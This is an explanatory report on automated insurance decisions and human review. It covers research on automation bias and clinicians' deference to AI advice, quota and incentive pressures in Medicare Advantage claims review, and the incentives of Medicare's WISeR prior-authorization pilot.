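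Many insurers handle simple applications without an underwriter. Lemonade sells 98% of its policies through a bot, AI Maya, and direct software connections. Another of its programs uses satellite data to find wildfires and blocks sales in the affected areas, so no underwriter considers the particular house when someone tries to buy home insurance near a fire.

In life insurance, a program might check an application against prescription and driving records and place the applicant in a risk class, which determines the price. A healthy 35-year-old who applies for modest coverage may get an offer within minutes. The program refers less clear cases to an underwriter, who can ask for a doctor's records or a blood test.

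Because underwriters can get new information, their review may be stronger than the review of a PxDx denial. For example, an applicant may take propranolol, a heart drug that doctors also prescribe to prevent migraines. A model given only the prescription may put her in a more expensive class, but an underwriter who learns from the doctor's notes that she takes it for migraines can move her back.

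An underwriter's freedom to depart from the recommendation varies by product. Life underwriters can generally change the risk class, though large policies may need a senior colleague's approval. For car and home insurance in most US states, the insurer files its prices and rules with the regulator, so an underwriter can correct the facts about a house but can't offer its owner a discount that the filed rules don't allow. Underwriters of business insurance often have more freedom to adjust a price for features the standard formula misses.

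Insurers see claims only from the people they insure, so they learn more about some underwriting mistakes than others. If an underwriter overrides a model to accept a risky driver, the driver's claims will eventually show whether that was wise. If the underwriter or the model turns away a safe driver, that person buys insurance elsewhere and the company never sees the accident-free years. A count of bad overrides will therefore make underwriters look worse at accepting people than at refusing them, even if they wrongly accept and wrongly refuse people equally often.

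Schwarcz also points out that a low override rate in claims work may partly reflect the extra trouble of overriding. An adjuster who rejects a recommendation has to think of reasons, take personal responsibility and often document the decision, while agreeing may take one click.

### How much professionals disagree without software

Human judgment without software is also unreliable. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) describes a test at a large insurance company. Managers wrote descriptions of cases like those their staff handled every day. Underwriters set premiums for some of the cases, and claims adjusters estimated the cost of others. Several people judged each case independently, without knowing that the test measured how much they differed.

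For each pair of people who had judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average. Executives expected differences of around 10%, but the median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. At those medians, one underwriter might price a policy at $9,500 and another at $16,700, and one adjuster might value a claim at $10,000 and another at about $15,500.

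The test measured disagreement rather than error, because nobody knew the correct figure for each case. But if two people set premiums $7,200 apart for the same case, at least one of them is wrong. That a customer's price or payment depended heavily on which employee handled the file is a serious argument for using software.

But consistency alone doesn't make a program fair. Suppose 100 injury claims are each worth $10,000 (these figures are also invented). If adjusters' payments are spread evenly between $6,000 and $14,000, they miss the right amount by $2,000 on average, but the overpayments and underpayments cancel out. A program that pays everyone $8,500 misses by only $1,500, so it looks more accurate, yet it underpays the group by $150,000. If adjusters could override it freely, much of the old variation would return. Correcting the program's setting would be better, but at most companies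 an adjuster handling one claim has neither the data to detect the error nor the authority to fix it.

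## Experiments on how people use automated advice

When a medical director upholds a recommended denial or an adjuster accepts a program's estimate, outsiders usually can't tell whether that person agreed with the software or deferred to it. Researchers can tell the difference in an experiment, because they know the right answer and can make the advice wrong on purpose. Psychologists tested people this way in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and medical researchers have recently run similar tests on doctors who use language models.

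### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the software missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

Suppose a program recommends ending a nursing home stay because the patient can walk 50 feet, but her therapist noted that she can do so only with two people holding her. A reviewer who accepts the recommendation without checking the therapist's notes makes an error of commission. If the program instead only highlights useful passages and skips the page about her fall the night before, a reviewer who reads just the highlights makes an error of omission, and the patient gets the same letter.

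### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known early experiment. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

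The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

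The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did better when the aid was right. But a student who always followed the aid without checking the gauges would have scored 88, so human monitoring added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy.

In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested possible remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned about both kinds of error during training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events. The result for pairs suggests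 that a nurse and a doctor who review the same insurance claim may make the same mistake if both see the same recommendation.

In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described by Aviation Today (2000), professional pilots also followed a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterward, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

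### Why people defer, and why rare errors are hard to catch

Researchers have proposed several causes, including limited attention, and more than one can affect the same decision. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that novices, experts and teams all make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. Skitka's results mostly fit that conclusion, though the training she tested did reduce errors of commission.

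Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a suggested answer, can affect even a person who reads everything. For example, an adjuster who would have valued an injury at $12,000 might see a suggestion of $8,500, read the same medical records, and value the injury at $9,500.

Shared responsibility may also matter. People often make less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka suggested that they treat a computer as another member of the group. In her first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered the question after the flights, so some may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

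When software is usually right, people have a sensible reason to check it less. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a proper check takes five minutes, even a reviewer who never misses an error will spend more than eight hours on checks for each one she finds. Almost every check confirms that the software was right, which makes the next check seem less useful. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis (Goddard, 2012), cites studies in which people became complacent about highly reliable aids and sometimes did better with less reliable ones. Improving a program can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

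### Older clinical decision aids

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on this bias, focusing on health care. The review covered 74 studies, mostly from medicine and aviation, and Goddard's thesis describes it in detail. Decision aids improved overall performance in most of the studies.

Goddard combined four experiments with similar designs to estimate the effect of wrong advice. Clinicians read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) in three of them, and nurses checked orders for drug infusions in the fourth. Participants who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for participants without the advice. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of error by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

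As the 42% figure shows, agreement with a wrong recommendation doesn't always mean deference, since many people would have made the same mistake on their own. A stricter test records each person's answer before and after the advice and counts how often they switch from right to wrong. In four such studies, people did this in 6 to 11% of all cases. In one of the four, the aid raised clinicians' share of correct answers from 29% to 50%, but they still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

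### Doctors and wrong advice from AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free recommendations. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

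Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group received correct advice on three of its six cases. If these doctors did as well as the first group on those three, the wrong advice lowered their scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

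The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be because good advice helped the first group. Still, the trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors trained in AI and found that cues about the advice's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

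Other researchers studied errors that the AI made by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of those in which this mistake was possible. Studies that report deference as a share of all decisions can make it look rare because the software was usually right.

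When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. Similarly, if a tool points an insurer's reviewer to a passage in a medical record that seems to support a wrong recommendation, checking the passage may make the reviewer more confident in that recommendation.

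The results from pathology are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumor cells, before and after seeing an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while good advice led them to correct a mistake in 29.

Pathologists were much harder to mislead in a randomized trial of AI for lung samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those errors (10%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. So experts can resist wrong advice even when it is rare, at least when they can examine the original sample.

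### Experience

Experience in the task gives some protection against wrong advice. The clearest figures come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

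| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost almost half of its accuracy. The study did not use a deployed AI system, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

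Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6% and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3%. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, a score above 1 meant that the supposed AI was misleading people. Medical students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9.

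Experience with a particular program may have the opposite effect. Goddard cites a study in which people monitored an automated system less well as they became familiar with it. A medical director with 20 years of practice and two years of using the same software has both kinds of experience, and these studies don't show which would matter more.

### People who reject good advice or follow it selectively

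People can also trust software too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on this topic find such aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In the ear infection study, however, senior doctors were less likely than students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

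Deference and aversion can occur in the same people. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians were wrong and the AI was right in 171 decisions, and the physicians failed to correct 61 of them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. Underuse may also explain this result.

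Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. But in one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice from either source when it fit a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

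Civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If selective use occurs in claims work, human review of fraud scores could make unequal treatment worse, because investigators would dismiss flags on some claimants more readily than flags on others.

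The most encouraging evidence about human review comes from real decisions. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

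The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could check each score against what the caller had said and the family's records. Cigna's medical directors have much less information to check a PxDx recommendation against.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

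The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people alone correctly identified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

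An update in October 2026 used almost entirely different studies, all on generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, selected 420 and extracted the results. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, so the second figure depends on a small part of the evidence. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other differences between the studies.

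These averages are seriously limited as a guide to claims review because most of the studies in the 2024 analysis measured overall performance, while the main job of a person reviewing recommended denials is to prevent wrongful ones. A reviewer could make an insurer's decisions less accurate overall and still protect patients if most of her mistakes were approving care that the plan did not have to cover.

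### Three reviewers and their final error rates

In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer accepts every recommendation, and another overrides 10% of them at random. A third reads the records, catches 70 of the 100 errors, and mistakenly reverses 30 of the 900 correct denials.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Final error rate |
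|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| Detects errors | 100 | 30 | 30 | 6% |

The random reviewer makes three times as many final errors as the one who detects errors. The random reviewer also does worse overall than the one who always agrees, though ten more patients who deserve coverage get it.

Suppose a better program makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the third reviewer is as skilled as before. She catches seven of the ten but mistakenly reverses 33 of the 990 correct denials. The final error rate is 3.6%, compared with 1% if she had always agreed. She has reduced wrongful denials from ten to three, but her employer would see that 33 of her 40 overrides were mistakes.

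In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she reverses. Her final error rate is *w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)*f*. This is lower than *w*, the error rate of someone who always agrees, only if *w* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For the third reviewer, the threshold is about 4.5%. If the software's error rate is below that, she would make fewer errors by always agreeing.

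That conclusion depends on treating the two errors as equally bad. If a wrongful denial does five times as much harm as a wrongful approval, her review is worthwhile as long as at least about 1% of the recommendations are wrong.

### How far the results apply to claims staff

The experiments give reason to doubt that a person's approval is an independent check, but claims work differs from them in ways that could make reviewers defer more or less often. In most of the experiments, participants had the evidence they needed to detect the error, so the results are a better guide to reviews of full medical records than to systems like PxDx.

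The rate of errors also differs. Researchers usually plant many errors so that they can measure the effect with few participants, as in the trial in Pakistan, where half of one group's recommendations were wrong. If an insurer's software is wrong much less often, its reviewers may be less vigilant than the people in the experiments. However, the AI in the lung pathology trial was wrong only 2% of the time and the pathologists adopted few of its errors, so a low error rate may not have this effect.

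Claims staff usually work faster than the people in the experiments. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, whereas the average for a PxDx claim at Cigna was 1.2 seconds, according to internal documents, a figure the company disputes. The evidence is mixed on whether haste increases deference to automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgment, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Goddard found studies in which a heavier workload increased reliance on software, and one in which a harder task made people check the data more closely. None of these studies tested a pace close to seconds per case.

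In most experiments, as in claims offices, people rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. With feedback, people using AI tended to do slightly better than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Without it, they tended to do slightly worse.

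The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. With both explanations and feedback, the combination was ahead by 0.30 standard deviations, and with explanations alone it was behind by 0.31. Berger and colleagues call the overall evidence tentative, and no study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The likely reason for the difference is that people who never learn which explanations accompanied wrong answers cannot learn which ones to distrust.

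Reviewers who handle denials seldom learn whether their decisions were right. Most patients don't appeal, and a successful appeal may come months later and go to someone else. A reviewer can therefore handle thousands of recommendations without learning much about where the software fails. Long experience in claims may protect reviewers less from the software's mistakes than the same number of years protected the radiologists, who can often learn from a later biopsy whether they were right.

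The employer's interest in the outcome is the hardest difference to assess. Experimenters generally want participants to be accurate, and don't save money when participants make one kind of mistake. An insurer can save money when a claim is wrongly denied, while the child-welfare screeners had strong reasons to worry about errors in either direction.

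## Workloads, targets and pay that encourage agreement

A reviewer who notices that the software's recommendation is wrong still has to decide whether to correct it. Correcting it takes time, usually requires a written explanation, and may count against her at her next evaluation. Unlike automation bias, these pressures can lead her to accept a recommendation she knows is doubtful.

### Time and paperwork

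Suppose a doctor has eight hours to review 32 requests (the figures are invented). Half are easy and take 5 minutes each, and half are hard and take 25. Then her employer installs software that approves the easy ones. If her manager still expects 32 reviews a day, the quota looks as reasonable as before, but every request is now hard and she has 15 minutes for each instead of the 25 she needs.

Overriding a recommendation takes a reviewer longer than accepting it. If accepting takes one minute and explaining a disagreement takes six, five overrides take an extra 25 minutes, enough time for her to review one hard case for another patient.

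Paperwork can also work in patients' favor. A medical denial normally takes more writing than an approval, because the insurer has to give reasons, so a hurried doctor has some incentive to approve. Templates weaken that incentive, and if software filled in the reasons, denying could become as quick as approving. In 2019 Humana revised the templates its reviewers used to deny stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. In an email obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a lead medical director called the changes "important for denial purposes". The Senate staff found that the new wording was generally clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately, so it may have helped patients too.

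In January 2019, CVS expected requests for surgeries and other procedures to grow by 16% that year in the division that covers its Medicare Advantage members, and the team that reviewed them to shrink by 9%, from 242 people to 220. Without more automation, each person would have had about 28% more requests. To keep the workload level, software would have had to take over more than a fifth of the requests that people would otherwise review.

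CVS was developing such software, but one of the main projects, Project Moses, did not start until August 2020 and then covered only a limited number of procedures. The staffing figures don't prove that reviewers had to rush, because they are a projection and other automation may have filled the gap.

### Targets

naviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast put direct pressure on staff to agree with software. A less direct measure can have a similar effect.

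In January 2022 a senior CVS employee sent a list of goals for the year that included the "MD referral rate", meaning how often staff passed requests to a doctor. According to Senate staff, the employee's boss replied that the company wanted to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals, but implied that success would depend partly on how often doctors denied the requests they received. The Senate staff concluded that this could increase the pressure on doctors to deny care.

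It is sensible to look at the doctors' denial rate, because if doctors approve most of the requests that nurses send them, the nurses could probably have approved many of them themselves. Suppose doctors receive 100 requests and deny 60 (again, invented figures). If nurses learn to approve 25 of the other 40, the doctors receive 75 requests and still deny 60. Their denial rate rises to 80%, and 25 patients get a faster answer. But the rate also rises to 80% if the doctors receive the same 100 requests and deny 80. A manager who looks only at the rate can't tell which happened, and a doctor who knows about the goal knows that every approval makes the referral look unnecessary.

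CVS also considered evaluating reviewers on savings. In April 2021 a vice president told colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business for 2022. One resulting proposal was Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities and reduce spending on their care. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November projected $77.3 million.

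CVS planned to set up a medical review team for post-acute care if the program succeeded, and to evaluate the team partly on how much it reduced stays in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. A doctor who correctly found that a patient needed two more weeks would have made the team's results look worse. CVS ended the program in 2023.

Managers can influence reviewers without any software. In a December 2021 training session, Humana stressed that long-term acute care hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and urged reviewers to put "surprise questions" to the doctors who recommended them. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. Part of the increase may be a return to normal, since Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic.

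### What a mistake costs the insurer

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, so money that the insurer doesn't spend on care can become profit. Suppose a nursing facility stay costs $12,000, a wrongly denied patient has a 10% chance of appealing and winning, and each lost appeal costs the insurer $500 in staff time (invented figures). The insurer loses $12,000 if it approves a stay that the patient doesn't need, but saves an average of $10,750 if it denies one that the patient does need. After a wrongful denial, it pays $12,500 one time in ten, or $1,250 on average, instead of the $12,000 it owed.

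Paying for the stay after losing an appeal is not much of a penalty, because the insurer owed that money anyway. In this example, a regulator would have to add a penalty of $107,500 each time a patient won an appeal to make wrongful denials unprofitable. If half of the wrongly denied patients appealed and won, a penalty of $11,500 would be enough.

A medical director can read a patient's record without thinking about these incentives, but the managers who set budgets and quotas can easily see what approved care costs.

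CVS estimated that it saved far more by denying requests for inpatient admission than it could save by approving them automatically. In an October 2022 presentation, it estimated that automatically approving as many as 174,000 requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each, while 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. Automatically approving one request that staff would have denied could therefore cancel the savings from about 145 other automatic approvals. Earlier that year, CVS had "de-prioritized" a plan to reduce the number of prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

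The $2.5 billion estimate shows that denials were valuable, but not how many were wrong, because it includes denials of care that patients didn't need. It probably overstates what CVS gained, because some patients would have needed other care instead, and some of the savings may have gone to employers that fund their own health plans.

Staff for the Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority selected these documents from more than 280,000 pages supplied by three insurers, so any emails in which managers told doctors to ignore costs would have been less likely to appear in the report. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed stable, which is some evidence that its reviewers did not become stricter, although requests for such care grew by 57.5% while enrollment grew by about 40%. None of the CVS documents described here records a reviewer who saw an error and accepted it because of a quota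 or target.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot that extends prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews 13 kinds of services, including steroid injections in the spine, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS set out the design in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

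A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company uses software to check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and the software may approve it without human review. The company must have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition.

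CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse care. For each refusal, it starts with the average past payment for the service in that region. It then subtracts a percentage for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, multiplies the result by the company's share and adjusts for quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, puts the share at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, which is also critical of the pilot, puts it at up to 25%.

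With an average payment of $2,000, a 3% reduction and a 20% share, a company would earn $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $388 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The formula gives managers a reason to prefer refusals, though it doesn't determine how the company pays its clinicians. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

### Safeguards on the payments

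CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, covers the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and loses the payment if the doctor or patient gets the refusal reversed. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce payments for late or inaccurate decisions, demand a corrective plan, or remove a company from the pilot.

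A company that loses the payment is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the extra work. If a second review costs $60 (an invented figure), a wrongful refusal worth $388 is profitable on average unless the chance of a reversal is above about 87%. The quality adjustment can affect all of a company's payments, but low scores reduce them by only 5 to 10%, according to records obtained by EFF. Removal from the pilot would cost a company much more.

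*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or denial patterns it questioned. CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix, the company for Washington state. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the plan was required because of missed deadlines, not the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

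A patient can go without care for weeks before a refusal is corrected. Virtix refused a steroid injection for Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington whose back pain had left him unable to walk, and he waited another four weeks for approval. Virtix should lose its payment because the refusal was reversed, but the payment formula does not account for the time he spent in pain. Virtix did not respond to a request for comment from More Perfect Union, the media organization that reported his case.

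### Early results

Approval rates vary widely. In Washington, one company approved 47% of the requests it decided through March 30, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. Innovaccer said in a 2026 presentation with the Ohio State Medical Association that it was approving about 80% in Ohio. In Texas, the initial rate was 62% and rose to 84% after human review, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of EFF's lawsuit.

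If the 62% in Texas were automatic approvals, clinicians approved 22 of the other 38 in every 100 requests, or 58%, so they were clearly not just rejecting whatever the software hadn't approved. But EFF took the figures from a newspaper article, and the additional approvals may include requests that doctors resubmitted with better documentation.

The pilot has also reduced the amount of care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said the study could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

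Some of the missing procedures may only have been delayed. At 16 Washington hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20, according to data cited in Citizens' Council for Health Freedom's *WISeR Introduces Prior Authorization Requirements into Traditional Medicare* (2026). A 15-day delay to every procedure would reduce the six-month count by about 8%, even if nobody went without treatment.

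CMS has begun to exempt doctors with good records. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), a doctor must have made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved. The company's decisions therefore determine who leaves the program, and it can keep a doctor in by refusing two requests out of ten. However, a doctor whose requests are nearly always approved brings the company little income and costs money to review, so the company may want that doctor exempted.

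Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot in the summer of 2026, but Republicans defeated the attempt in a party-line vote. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS plans to add more services.

### The case for reviews that save money

Doctors have financial incentives too. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a clinic earns more by providing more services, whether or not patients benefit. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. Average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on services now in the pilot.

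CMS cites earlier programs as evidence that prior authorization works. Medicare spent $51 million on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, in the second half of 2019 and $35 million in the second half of 2023. CMS attributes part of the decline to prior authorization. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. This is stronger evidence than a fall in spending because it measured what happened to patients, but it covers only one service.

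Automation can also give reviewers more time for difficult cases. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reported that an AI tool let it process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. The doctor in the earlier example would have 30 minutes for each of her 16 hard cases if her employer lowered the quota when the software took over the easy ones.

Insurers that refuse too much care can lose hospitals from their networks. In a March 2024 survey cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 19% of health systems said they had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023. Another 61% had decided to leave Medicare Advantage entirely within two years or were considering it. Hospitals are probably reacting more to an insurer's general conduct, including slow payment, than to any one denial.

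Appeals give insurers another reason to decide claims carefully. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases that might lead to an appeal, with the stated goal of "making the correct decision early in the process". The Senate staff suspected that the company might be focusing on patients who were likely to appeal rather than on wrongful denials in general. If so, patients who were too ill or confused to appeal would benefit least from the more careful review.

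### The senators' questions in July 2026

On July 14, 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Tim Noel. Their letter (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026) cites federal inspectors' findings that the company denied 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers.

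The senators asked whether UnitedHealthcare still barred AI and other predictive tools from making final denials in Medicare Advantage, and which tools it used. They also wanted copies of any policies introduced since October 2025 to keep these tools from "unduly influencing the work of human clinicians". They set a deadline of July 28.

A policy can require doctors to use their own judgment without giving them more time to do so. The senators also asked how many people had reviewed requests for post-acute care each year since 2023, how many of them were doctors, and how many requests for admission the company had processed. Those numbers would roughly show each reviewer's workload and whether it had grown as the company used more software.

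## What review times, agreement rates and appeals reveal

Outsiders can't tell from a denial whether the doctor who signed it studied the record or never opened it. Staffing numbers like those the senators requested would show roughly how much time reviewers had, but not how they used it. An insurer can learn more, because its software can record how long each case was on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened and how often she rejected a recommendation. Outsiders mostly see the results of appeals. Each of these measures can expose some careless reviewers and miss others.

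### Time and opened files

A very short review time is good evidence that nobody read the record. The disputed average for a PxDx claim at Cigna was 1.2 seconds, too short for a doctor to read even a one-page note. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care, because the recorded time includes interruptions such as phone calls, and writing up a denial takes time even if the reviewer decided at a glance.

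As with PxDx, an average can hide large differences between cases. A doctor who averages five minutes may spend 30 seconds on each of nine cases and 45.5 minutes on the tenth. To detect this, the insurer would need the time spent on each case and preferably the length of each record. Even these data would not show whether a review was short because a tool found the relevant page quickly or because the reviewer skipped the other pages.

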